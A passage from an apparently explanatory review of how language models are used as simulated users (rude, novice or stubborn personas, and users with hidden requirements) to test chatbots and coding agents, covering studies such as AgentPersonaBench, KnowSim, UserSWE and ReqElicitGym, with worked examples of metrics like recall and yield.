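| Opening message | "Hi! Could you help me plan dinners for the week? I'm out of ideas and it's only Monday." | "Need dinners for the week. Keep it short." | "I was wondering about dinners for the week, maybe? Unless that's too much at once." |
| Later messages | Two or three friendly sentences | A few words | Long when thinking aloud, otherwise short |
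| The assistant asks about allergies and cooking time together | Answers both questions | Answers one and ignores the other | Answers one, then asks whether it matters |
| The assistant suggests peanut noodles after hearing about the allergy | Points out the problem and waits for another idea | "I said no peanuts." | Mentions the allergy again, but as a question |
| Giving up | Leaves after several failed attempts | Leaves after the second mistake | Doesn't leave, but settles for hour-long recipes on a Tuesday |

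All three users need the same things: seven dinners, no peanuts and no more than thirty minutes of cooking on weekdays. The warm user can chat about Monday, but a remark that the family is tired of pasta would add a new requirement and spoil the comparison.

If a prompt describes the user only as "rude", the model has to fill in most of this table itself. A developer gets more control by describing specific behaviour, especially behaviour that can be counted. "Leaves after the second mistake" is easier to check than "is impatient", and software can enforce it, much as Chen and colleagues use fixed rules to choose the user's next step.

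### Evidence that tone instructions work

Personas control message length most clearly. With the travel chatbot, Nakano and colleagues found that simulated users with high elaborateness wrote an average of 50.7 words per message, against 21.3 for those with low elaborateness. Anthropomorphism made much less difference to length (30.1 words against 26.7), and the researchers saw no major differences when they read the conversations. A model seems to follow an instruction about how much to say more readily than one about how to regard the chatbot.

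Nakano and colleagues measured how varied the messages were, assuming that more variety exposes more faults. They didn't count the faults, but they noticed that the talkative users tended to wander into small talk and that the chatbot then often failed to collect the information it needed.

Mayr and colleagues counted breakdowns, which are replies that make it hard for the user to continue the conversation, and used GPT-4o to detect them. They tested the tourist chatbot and an assistant that helps people set goals, each in five runs of ten conversations with standard users and five more runs with challenging users.

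| Average per run of ten conversations | Tourist chatbot, standard users | Tourist chatbot, challenging users | Goal assistant, standard users | Goal assistant, challenging users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breakdown | 6.8 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Total breakdowns | 22.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 30.8 |
| Chatbot replies per conversation | 9.1 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 22.8 |
| Breakdowns per 100 replies | 25 | 23 | 3 | 13 |

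The goal assistant had far more trouble with challenging users, even after accounting for the longer conversations. The tourist chatbot's result is less clear. More of its conversations contained a breakdown, but the conversations were also longer, and the breakdown rate per reply, derived from the other figures, hardly changed. However, the chatbot crashed more often, in 40% of conversations instead of 16%, because its language model produced output in an invalid format.

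The detector is another source of doubt, because it disagreed with human annotators about a third of the time on English test data. Such errors wouldn't matter much if they were equally common with both groups of users, but sarcasm could confuse the detector as well as the chatbot. However, Mayr and colleagues inspected conversations by hand and confirmed that the challenging users had exposed relevant faults.

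A real fault in the assistant may have little to do with the user's tone. In one conversation, the tourist chatbot recommends a restaurant called The Pint Shop to Ava. After some sarcasm, she names the restaurant and gives the number of people, the day and the time in one plain sentence. The chatbot asks for the time in another format, then asks whether she wants a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi, and then says it cannot find The Pint Shop in its database. A polite user could easily have run into the same problem. To find out whether sarcasm contributed, a developer would have to repeat the conversation with the same task and a different tone.

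Tone had less influence on patience. Mayr and colleagues' challenging users include impatient and frustrated ones, who might be expected to leave early, yet the challenging conversations lasted longer on average than the standard ones. This may be partly because other challenging users are confused or repetitive. But all the personas also share the same stopping rule, which has no provision for impatient users to stop sooner. They end the conversation when the chatbot closes it, when there is no progress or when it can't realistically continue.

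Agarwal and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a customer-support agent with four kinds of customer: impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious. In three of its four conversations, the impatient customer was still talking when the software reached its limit of 10 or 15 steps.

The aggressive customer was the hardest persona to portray. A judge model gave it the lowest score for persona adherence in all five tasks. Its average was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for the analytical customer. Each score comes from a single conversation, but the pattern is consistent and fits the tendency of models trained as helpful assistants to soften rudeness.

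Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that personality predicts when the agent will fail, but their evidence is weak. The judge failed the agent in only two of 19 conversations, one with the impatient customer and one with the aggressive customer, both of whom asked for their latest transactions. The scores were 0.685 and 0.678, just under the pass mark of 0.70. When the researchers repeated each case 16 times and checked whether the agent had completed the task, it succeeded 16 times with the impatient customer, 14 with the aggressive one, 16 with the anxious one and 15 with the analytical one. Differences this small could be due to chance.

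Andrés and colleagues used human listeners instead of a judge model. Each testing service called the same financial-services agent in 15 scenarios with each of the three personas. Ten people compared each pair of recordings and chose, for example, the caller who sounded calmer, more polite or more patient. For Olivia, the blunt caller, the researchers reversed these choices, so the service whose Olivia sounded less patient won.

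Of the services, Evalion scored highest for persona adherence (whether its callers sounded like the right person), with 57.3 out of 100, ahead of Cekura with 52.8 and Coval with 50.8. The services differed much more in whether their callers stuck to the scenario and raised the right problems, with scores from 37.2 to 63.7. Three of the five researchers work for Evalion, which is a reason for caution about the ranking.

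These scores are also relative. A listener can judge that one Olivia is angrier than another, but the comparison can't show whether either is as angry as a real customer. All three services could have produced callers who were too polite. Recordings of people playing the same roles would have given a reference point, and the researchers plan to add human callers in later work.

### From wording to actions

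A simulated user can match a persona's tone without behaving as that person would. For example, a simulated parent of a child with a peanut allergy may sound worried but still accept peanut noodles because the assistant recommends them warmly, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personas affect models' choices. Each model gets a full profile with hundreds of details, which might include being vegan, and then an ordinary task, such as choosing dinner, that doesn't mention veganism. The 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits in four settings: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop app. In most cases, a program checks the model's choice. In the vegan chat, the model plays a user who asks for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps tempting it with animal products, suggesting, for example, just one salmon night.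 A judge model passes the simulated user only if it refuses every time.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in line with its persona in 84.7% of tasks, and the weakest did so in 50.5%. Personas can change actions, at least with a good model. But Huang and colleagues also describe failures by strong models. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each played someone sceptical of social media who was setting up a new device, both completed the setup without difficulty but chose photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

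Chat was the hardest setting for 15 of the 20 models, and consistency fell most for everyday preferences. The median model kept to its persona's food preferences in 81.2% of questionnaires but only 49.3% of chats. Models were more consistent on health, values and attitudes to risk, with medians of at least 71.4% in every setting. The median in chat was 68.8% for communication style, the group of traits closest to tone.

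The questionnaires and chats didn't all cover the same situations, so the researchers also matched 140 scenarios across the four settings and ran them with six OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra did about as well in chat (85.7%) as in the questionnaire (85.0%), but the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 points lower in chat than in the questionnaire. A cheap model may therefore be a poor choice for the simulated user, even if it can describe its persona accurately when asked. Success in one setting also didn't guarantee success in another. Astra passed 64.3% of the scenarios in all four settings, and Luna passed 37.9%.

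Combining traits lowered the scores further. GPT-6 Luna (a different model from GPT-5.6 Luna) passed 74.4% of tasks with one trait to maintain and 45.7% of tasks with several, usually three. If three independent traits each survived 74.4% of the time, all three would survive together only about 41% of the time, so the drop does not show that combining traits makes each one harder to keep. Huang and colleagues make the same point. Even so, a simulated user who should be rude, in a hurry and short of money is more likely to slip out of character than one with a single trait.

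### Drift in long conversations

A persona may also fade as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other, and found significant drift from those instructions within eight rounds. They traced the drift to the model's attention mechanism, which gives less weight to the initial instructions as the conversation grows. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the eight-round figure may not apply to current models.

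Newer evidence is indirect. The chats in Huang and colleagues' benchmark show that users can abandon a preference under pressure, but the researchers did not vary conversation length and warn against treating it as the cause. Agarwal and colleagues did not find lower persona scores in longer conversations. The impatient customer scored 0.74 in a three-step conversation and 0.83 in a fifteen-step one. These were different tasks, though, and a score for the whole conversation could hide a decline towards the end.

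A simulated user can fall out of character because the assistant pressures it or because the conversation is long, and these problems need different fixes. If a simulated parent gives in to a persuasive assistant, the persona should state more firmly what the parent will never accept. If a rude user slowly becomes pleasant, the developer can repeat the persona just before each new message, where it is more likely to affect the reply. Scoring the first few and last few messages separately would reveal a gradual change, as would reading them, which is quick for a small sample.

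### Typical users and difficult users

A persona may stay in character for a whole conversation and still represent hardly anyone. Batzner and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies that gave language models personas and found that only 35% discussed whether those personas were representative. Asking a generator for "diverse" personas doesn't make them representative. A hundred personas might include a sarcastic traveller, an anxious pensioner and a delivery rider, but in very different proportions from the chatbot's real users. Nakano and colleagues add that a biased generator may leave out some kinds of people altogether.

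A stress test meant to find faults needs difficult users, not typical ones. The Pint Shop conversation proves that the tourist chatbot can recommend a restaurant and then lose track of it, regardless of how many tourists resemble Ava. Agarwal and colleagues likewise describe their personas as "controlled, reproducible stress profiles rather than validated human proxies". Even so, the messages should be ones that a real person might send. If a simulated user contradicts itself in every sentence, the resulting confusion may not reveal a fault worth fixing.

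The share of difficult personas in a test matters when the developer uses the results to estimate how often an assistant goes wrong, or to choose between two assistants. Suppose assistant A fails with 5% of ordinary users and 40% of difficult ones, while assistant B fails with 10% and 20%. In a test where half the users are difficult, A fails 22.5% of the time and B 15%, so B looks better. If only one real user in ten is difficult, A fails 8.5% of the time and B 11%, so A is the better choice. The two are equal when 20% of users are difficult. The developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how many real users are difficult, perhaps from customer-service records. Without one, reporting the two groups separately, as Mayr and colleagues do, is safer than combining them into a single score.

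## Simulating novices and experts

Playing a beginner is harder for a language model than playing a rude user, because the model has to leave out knowledge rather than add a behaviour. Suppose an assistant tells the parent planning family dinners to "deglaze the pan and reduce by half". A parent who rarely cooks would ask what that means, or guess wrongly. A language model playing this parent can interpret the term, so it may carry on as though the instruction were clear, and the assistant would then pass a test it should have failed.

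A language model can't "unknow" a method it learned in training, so that knowledge shapes its answers even when it plays a beginner who has never learned the method and couldn't use it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. Developers can leave the scoring criteria out of the simulated user's prompt, but doing so doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

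There are three main ways to set a user's expertise, and developers can combine them:

- **A label**, such as the "novice", "intermediate" or "expert" that the AlignMind researchers assigned at random.
- **An explicit list** of what the user knows and believes.
- **Rules for visible behaviour**: how precisely the user describes a problem, what cause they suspect and what it takes to change their mind.

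### Labels and weak students

School and university exams are a good way to test labels such as "weak student", because every question has a right answer and real students have already taken them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and both halves of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models answered with no persona and then as a weak, average or strong student. Their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 92.4% on SAT mathematics with no persona and 91.4% as a weak student. On the medical exam, 12 of the 21 models scored higher as weak students than with no persona. The prompts said little about what a weak student is like and gave no examples of typical mistakes, so the study tested only the label, and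 a fuller prompt might work better.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used the answers 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils gave to questions about short texts. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and warned them that the student might not always be right. Each simulated pupil got the same questions as a real one. The real pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the real pupils' than any model's was. The more capable of two Gemini models was less realistic. Balog and Bakken also asked two models to play a below-average student instead, and one largely ignored the instruction.

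Matching the children's average score isn't enough either. As a control, the researchers randomly changed the simulated pupils' correct answers to wrong ones until the averages matched, but the mistakes weren't on the questions that children find hard.

The same thing happens in conversation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 real chats between mathematics tutors and pupils. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the pupil's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one. When the pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same error 2.2% of the time. This rose only to 18.7% when its prompt included a summary of that conversation, including the pupil's errors. Small models trained on real pupils' messages made the same error between 5% and 8% of the time without such a summary. Some mismatch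 is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every error a child will make. But the prompted models also answered correctly too often, which is a more serious problem for a test. In research that *StudentSim* (2026) reviews, teachers found simulated students too attentive and their language too sophisticated.

### Patients reading discharge notes

A model's excess knowledge is a particular problem if a developer wants to find out whether patients will understand a medical document. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They chose four hospital discharge notes, one for each combination of short or long and simple or difficult. Each of 99 people recruited online read three notes and answered ten questions per note. Eight questions were about information in the note, such as diagnosis or medications, and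 two were about how clear or difficult it seemed. Four models answered the same questions as personas that varied in education, gender and how often they saw a doctor, answering each question ten times per persona.

The models were too good at finding information. On three of the four notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis, while 54% to 87% of people said the note didn't provide them. All four models chose "not provided" and "I don't know" less often than people did. The people may sometimes have been right, because the information was missing or ambiguous in places. A model that fills such a gap, by skilled reading or by guessing, hides a fault in the note.

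When asked for an opinion, however, Sonnet's less educated personas rated the notes as less clear than real readers without a college degree did. Those readers' most common rating was "very clear" for three of the four notes. The model seems to have followed a stereotype of how such readers feel while still reading the notes like an expert.

The results depended heavily on the model. On four questions per note about whether the reader could find particular information, Sonnet gave people's most common answer 24% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. Having to reply with a single letter may have made the models look more certain. The human readers were not patients who had just left hospital, so the comparison may understate how confusing the notes are in practice.

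### Denying knowledge and still using it

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that asking a simulated user whether it knows a term isn't enough to catch this problem. They paired obscure real items with invented ones that looked similar, such as psyllium husk, a dietary fibre, and "Psyllyer humb". Then they told a persona that it had never heard of the item and asked it to rate the item on a seven-point scale. If the persona were really ignorant, the real and invented items should get about the same rating.

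Across five models and 88 pairs, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts. Real household chemicals with a documented hazard scored 0.57 points lower than theirs. But when the researchers asked two of the models directly about 24 real items, neither claimed to know any of them in its 96 answers.

The effect is fairly small. By comparison, expert personas, which could use what they knew, rated the good items at least 2.8 points above the bad ones. Some of the gap may also come from the names, since an invented name can't match a real one perfectly. But the result suggests that interviewing a simulated novice isn't a reliable way to check it, because the parent may say it has no idea what deglazing is and then deglaze the pan without trouble.

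### Listing what the user knows

A developer can sometimes take away information that a model can't ignore. Balog and Bakken had the model read a text and write down at most four facts from it. They then removed the text, so the model had to answer from its notes. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap between the simulated and real average scores fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. With GPT-5.4, it fell from 28.7 to 12.9. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement seems to come mostly from limiting the number of facts.

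This still didn't produce children's mistakes. The difficulty of questions for Flash-Lite had a correlation of 0.30 with their difficulty for real pupils, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. The method also requires the answers to be in a text that the developer can remove, so it can't remove knowledge held in the model itself, such as how to cook.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a list to conversations in which the user learns. A model first breaks a topic into concepts and records which ones a person must understand before others. For example, a cook has to know what simmering is before learning to reduce a sauce. The simulated user starts at one of four levels on each concept: unaware, struggling, partial understanding or good understanding. A novice starts with fewer concepts at the higher levels than an advanced user. Simulated users can't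 bring up concepts they are unaware of, and they make mistakes with the ones they are struggling with.

After each reply from the assistant, a model judges how well it explained each concept, and fixed rules update the list:

1. A good explanation raises the user's understanding of a concept by one level.
2. A brief mention can make an unaware user start struggling with a concept, but can't take them any further.
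3. Understanding of a concept can't run ahead of the concepts it depends on.
4. Too much difficult material at once slows down learning.

The simulated user therefore needs at least three replies to go from unaware to good understanding, including two that explain the concept well, however much the model simulating the user already knows. Under these rules, though, the user never forgets anything, and the list records how well they understand a concept but not which false belief they hold about it.

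To check the simulator, the researchers sorted people into levels with a ten-question test and collected 705 of their conversations with assistants. They then examined pairs of assistants or teaching styles for which people's results clearly differed. KnowSim ranked the pair in the same order as the human results in 27 of 37 comparisons on mathematics and 26 of 35 on specialist questions. Agreement was highest for novices, at 23 of 25 across both subjects, but no better than chance for intermediate users in mathematics.

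It is less certain that updating the list helps. The only measure that all the simulators shared was ratings of the interaction, on which KnowSim agreed with people in 77% of 22 comparisons (about 17). A simulated user with a fixed profile of knowledge, like the mathematics students that Dou and colleagues simulate, agreed in 73% (about 16), and one with only a level label agreed in 68% (about 15). KnowSim's lead over the fixed profile is therefore a single comparison.

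The list does make failures easier to diagnose. Across nine assistants, 65% of the concepts explained to simulated novices were wasted because the user lacked the background or was overloaded. With advanced users, the main fault was repetition, since they already understood 89% of the concepts explained. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but also overloaded them more than most other assistants did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall with advanced users. These results partly reflect the simulation's rules, since a simulated novice can't skip a step even where a real one might.

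### Rules for describing a problem

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents from the Chinese technology company Tencent, takes the third approach. It controls how the user reports a bug and how firmly they hold an opinion about its cause, rather than trying to specify everything they know about software. The user can describe the symptom clearly or vaguely. They can offer no cause, the correct cause, or a mistaken one, which they either drop after a reasoned explanation or defend until they see hard evidence. These options give eight combinations.

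Suppose a program exports dates that are one day early because it converts the time zone twice. The table below shows how each user might open the conversation, and the last column gives the share of real coding sessions that began that way.

| Symptom | Cause offered | Possible opening | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | "Exported dates are a day early." | 52.98% |
| Clear | Correct | "Exported dates are a day early. Is the time zone applied twice?" | 19.03% |
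| Clear | Mistaken, drops it | "Exported dates are a day early. Maybe it's the template?" | 0.90% |
| Clear | Mistaken, defends it | The same opening | 1.46% |
| Vague | None | "The export looks off." | 22.93% |
| Vague | Correct | "The export looks off. Is the time zone applied twice?" | 0.91% |
| Vague | Mistaken, drops it | "The export looks off. Maybe it's the template?" | 0.20% |
| Vague | Mistaken, defends it | The same opening | 0.24% |

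Two of the users describe the symptom clearly and blame the template. The agent replies that the template only prints the date it receives, so the fault must come earlier. One user accepts this, stops suggesting causes and goes back to describing what they see. The other insists that the time zone is fine and the template is broken. If the agent gives in and edits the template, it wastes a turn and the bug remains. If the agent instead prints the date just before the template receives it and shows that it is already a day early, the user concedes. This user needs a test, a reproduction of the bug or a fact from the code, whereas a good explanation is enough for the first.

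The frequencies come from a coding assistant in commercial use inside a company. Wu and colleagues started with 20,859 sessions and kept the 13,530 in which the code changed. A language model labelled the users' messages, and the researchers read ten sessions per category and agreed with its label every time. They also measured how users changed from one message to the next, because someone who starts with a vague complaint may later describe the problem exactly. For each bug, they drew a sequence of personas in advance, so every agent got the same sequence. There is little data on the rarest openings. Only 27 sessions began with a vague symptom and a mistaken cause that the user later dropped.

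The four kinds of mistaken opening together make up 2.8% of sessions. At that rate, about two sessions in this 72-bug test would begin with one. A realistic mix of openings is therefore a poor test of how an agent corrects users.

These rules don't measure expertise directly, since an experienced programmer can also be wrong and stubborn, but a developer can check in the transcript whether the simulated user followed them. The rules don't stop the simulated user from revealing knowledge a real user wouldn't have, because the model that writes its messages also judges the agent's work and sees the test results. A model from another family therefore reviews each message. In one task, the agent had to remove titles from authors' names. The first model drafted a user message that contained details of the scoring, and the reviewer cut it down to one thing a user could see, which was that the saved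 name still had "Mr." in it.

### How the coding agents' results changed

Wu and colleagues ran four agents on 50 bugs with the changing user and again with a user who was always clear and always right about the cause. With a limit of five turns, an agent scores 1 for fixing the bug in one turn, 0.8 for two turns and so on down to 0.2 for five, and 0 if it fails. A turn in which it doesn't edit the code counts as half a turn.

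| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three of the four did worse and took longer with the changing user. The differences are modest, and some could be chance. A user who is always right also gives the agent the diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of clearer language from that of extra help. Such users are also rare, since only 0.72% of the real sessions stayed clear and correct for five messages in a row.

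The researchers also compared bugs with clear openings and bugs with vague ones, using all 72 bugs and 11 agents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.656 on bugs with clear openings and 0.388 on those with vague ones, while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 0.516 and 0.604. The two groups contain different bugs, so one group may be harder to fix than the other. That difference in difficulty can't explain why the gap varies between agents, but with only 17 vague openings, the margins of error are wide.

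### When the novice learns too quickly

If a simulated novice understands everything immediately, the test can't show that a real beginner would have understood. A developer can still check whether the assistant asked what the user already knew, whether it backed up a correction with evidence and whether the finished work was right, because none of these checks relies on the user's apparent understanding.

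Comparisons between assistants are riskier. Suppose one assistant explains a recipe in small steps and another explains it in one dense paragraph. A simulated novice who already knows how to cook will finish sooner with the second assistant, which may then score higher even though a real beginner might give up halfway through the paragraph. KnowSim guards against this by using rules to determine what the simulated user has learned, but the result then depends on how well those rules describe real learners.

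Complaints from a simulated novice also need careful interpretation. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a persona may report confusion because the model predicts that such a person would be confused. The evidence of a problem is stronger when the simulated user misreads an instruction and does the wrong thing, and the developer can see why the wording led to the mistake.

A developer can also test the simulated novice by deleting a crucial step from the assistant's explanation. If the novice completes the task anyway, it isn't relying on the explanation. Using invented facts, such as the refund rules of a fictional shop, makes the test stricter because the model can't already know them. But invented facts only rule out prior knowledge. Balog and Bakken's models had the same texts as the children and still understood them far too well, so a developer who wants to claim that beginners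 can follow an explanation has to test it with real beginners.

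## Hiding requirements for the assistant to uncover

Unlike the AlignMind study, an elicitation test uses a fixed list of implicit requirements written before the conversation. The simulated user reveals a requirement only when the assistant asks about it, and the developer counts how many requirements the assistant uncovers.

Assistants often don't ask at all. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from 250 complete requests to a commercial AI assistant and gave the shortened versions to seven models. No model asked a question in more than 10.8% of cases. Two people who could see what was missing from 100 of these requests thought at least 96% of them called for a question.

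### The disclosure rule

A disclosure rule fixes when the simulated user may reveal each hidden item. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the user writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user actually wants restaurant recommendations for a business dinner near University Avenue, at around $120 per person and preferably in a private room. After each message from the assistant, the test goes through these steps:

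1. Classify the message. A final answer ends the interview, while a question leads to the next step.
2. Compare the question with the items that are still hidden. The meaning has to match, but the wording doesn't, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" touches the budget.
3. If the question touches an item, reveal that item in a short, natural reply and add nothing else.
4. If it touches none, give a neutral answer, such as "no particular preference".
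5. Cross off the revealed item, so that asking again earns nothing.

Designers must decide in advance how the simulated user answers questions that cover several requirements. If the assistant asks about the city and the occasion together, Zhang and colleagues' user answers both parts. If it asks "any requirements for your meal?", the user mentions the business dinner but withholds the budget and the private room. Without that limit, an assistant could get the whole list by opening every conversation with "tell me everything I should know". But a real diner might answer such a question in full, so the rule makes the simulated user less forthcoming than some people are.

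The neutral answer can also influence the assistant. In *ReqElicitGym*, the user politely indicates that it doesn't care. Zhang and colleagues' user picks a reply at random from a set that includes "you decide for me" and "I haven't decided yet". The first lets the assistant choose, while the second invites it to ask again later. Nobody checked whether these replies are true of the user. The owner of a new website might care a great deal about which languages it supports, even if no annotator listed languages as a requirement.

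### Recall and yield

Suppose that, besides the peanut allergy and the thirty-minute limit on weekdays, the parent planning family dinners has three more hidden requirements, making five in all: nobody eats fish, the oven is broken, and a grandparent comes on Sundays. The assistant asks six questions before it writes the menu:

| Question | Reply | New items |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does anyone have an allergy? | "My son can't have peanuts." | 1 |
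| 2. How long can you cook on weekdays? | "Half an hour at most." | 1 |
| 3. Do you have a favourite cuisine? | "Not really." | 0 |
| 4. Is there anything the family won't eat? | "Fish." | 1 |
| 5. Would you like a shopping list? | "I don't mind." | 0 |
| 6. Are there any allergies I should know about? | "I mentioned that earlier." | 0 |

If the list has $K$ hidden items and the assistant brings out $R$ of them with $n$ questions, then

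$$\text{recall} = \frac{R}{K} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6, \qquad \text{yield} = \frac{R}{n} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

Recall measures how much the assistant found, and yield measures how well it used the parent's time. A developer needs both because an assistant can raise its recall by asking too many questions and its yield by stopping after the easy ones.

Neither measure takes account of order, so ReqElicitGym adds one that does. An item found with question $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$ points, and the total is divided by the best total possible for an interview of that length. Here the assistant earns $1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 2.06$ out of 2.95, or 0.70. If it had found the same three items with its last three questions, it would have scored 0.40. But all these measures weight every item equally, so missing the peanut allergy lowers the score no more than missing the grandparent.

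### Faults in the simulated user

The measures are only as good as the simulated user's discipline. Here is what happens to the same interview when the user breaks the rule once:

| What the simulated user does | Recall | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Volunteers the broken oven while answering the allergy question | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Withholds the fish and answers question 4 with "nothing in particular" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
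| Invents a love of Thai food, and the assistant asks two more questions about it | 0.60 | 0.38 |

If the simulated user volunteers a requirement, the assistant gets credit for a question it never asked. Withholding a requirement most hurts assistants that ask good questions, because a poor question would have received a neutral answer anyway. Inventing a requirement doesn't change recall in this example, but it wastes questions, and the assistant may then write a Thai menu even though Thai food isn't on the reference list.

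The effect of volunteering depends on how the test awards credit. The table counts items in the user's replies. If a test instead credits only questions about a hidden item, an attentive assistant that the user has already told about the oven won't ask about it and will lose the point.

Simulated users make mistakes often enough to matter. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to volunteer all the relevant information at the start. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of assistants that carry out everyday tasks, cites a check of the simulated user that τ²-bench inherited from τ-bench. The check found some kind of error in 40 to 47% of conversations, compared with 16% in the newer telecom domain, where the user had less freedom.

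Developers have tried several ways to keep simulated users from leaking hidden requirements. MultiVerse limits its user to answering questions from a written list, with 268 hidden items across 199 tasks. *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests shopping and travel assistants, uses a second model to check each of the simulated user's replies against the user's instructions. If a reply is inconsistent with them, the simulated user generates a new one, up to five times. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) doesn't tell the simulated user its preferences, so it can't leak them. That works when the assistant is supposed to infer the preferences from other information, but not when it is supposed to learn them by interviewing the user.

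### ReqElicitGym

ReqElicitGym, from February 2026, applies the method to simulated users who want a website. In one opening request, the user asks for a site to search for stocks and generate reports, but doesn't say how the search should work or what the reports should contain.

The researchers took 101 website descriptions from an existing coding benchmark. Three doctoral students, each with more than four years' experience of software engineering, worked backwards from them:

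1. They rewrote each description as a complete set of requirements.
2. They wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions and left out the details.
3. They compared the two and marked every missing detail as an implicit requirement.

One of the researchers then looked for gaps, inconsistencies and opening requests that revealed too much. Successive rounds of review found 26 problems, then nine, then none. The final set has 632 hidden requirements, with 2 to 12 per website and an average of 6.3. Each concerns interaction (what visitors can do), content (what the site shows) or style (how it looks).

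Two copies of GPT-5.2 run the interview, in which the assistant may ask one question per message and has at most 20 turns. One copy, the evaluator, classifies each message from the assistant as clarifying an earlier point, probing for something new or finishing, and decides whether it touches a requirement that is still hidden. The other copy plays the user. Its prompt contains the conversation and only the requirement that the question touched, if there is one, so it can't volunteer the others. The weakness is that if the evaluator fails to recognise a fair question, the user withholds the answer and the assistant also loses the point.

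All seven models did badly. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest recall, at 0.32, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.08. GPT-5.2 reached only 0.13, although it used nearly all 20 turns in almost every interview. From these averages, DeepSeek found roughly one requirement every six turns and GPT-5.2 one every 25. These rates are less certain than the recall figures, because the paper also reports that 22% of GPT-5.2's probing questions succeeded, though that figure covers only 437 questions and 101 interviews of this length would contain about 2,000. Letting the models reason before each question made them find requirements earlier but didn't reliably raise recall. DeepSeek's recall fell to 0.19 because it stopped after about six turns instead of eleven.

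Newer models have replaced these seven, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. The seven models found some of the hidden requirements about interaction and content but no more than 1% of those about style, and they hardly ever asked how the website should look.

An assistant can find style requirements when prompted to ask about them. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, gave GPT-5.1 a structured checklist of topics and a procedure for choosing the next one. Recall rose from 0.13 to 0.69 overall and reached 0.55 for style requirements. Some of this gain may come from the checklist matching how the answer key is organised. It has the same three headings that the annotators used (interaction, content and style), and its details come from the training portion of the same website benchmark. But six people with software backgrounds who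 played clients also rated this interviewer more effective than three others, giving it 5.87 out of 7 and the next best 5.11.

### Replaying 33 interviews

ReqElicitGym also checks whether its simulated user reveals requirements when a person would. The test uses 33 interviews, 15 about software for a hair and nail salon and 18 about a booking system for ski resorts, with 555 interviewer turns in total. At each turn, the simulated user receives the conversation up to that point and answers in place of the person. The test records whether each of them disclosed a requirement.

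Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0.78 for the salon and 0.69 for the ski resorts). The simulated user had a false positive rate of 8% (disclosing something the person hadn't) and a false negative rate of 13% (not disclosing something the person had).

This was an easier task than a live interview. In the replay, human annotations told the simulated user whether each question was relevant, but in a live test it relies on the evaluator for that. In a separate test, the evaluator missed 9% of relevant questions. If its misses and the simulated user's were independent, about one relevant question in five would fail to bring out the requirement. The replay also restored the real conversation before every turn, so one bad answer couldn't affect the rest of the interview.

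The "real users" were probably mostly students playing a role. The scenarios and the number of interviews for each exactly match those in *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), so the transcripts are probably the same, although the ReqElicitGym paper doesn't say so. In *LLMREI*, the stakeholders were mostly computer science students aged 20 to 30. Each read a description of a salon or ski resort, played its representative and answered a chatbot's questions. If these are the same interviews, the replay compared a model answering from a list with students answering from a briefing sheet. It would show that the simulated user follows a brief much as a person does, but the owner of a real salon might reveal more, less or different information.

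Korn and colleagues tested how well the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, could conduct the interviews. They derived 8 requirements from the salon scenario and 12 from the ski scenario, then checked each interview's summary against the list. With a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partially elicited 12.8%. The headline figure of 73.7% is the sum of these. Counting each partially elicited requirement as half would give 67.3%.

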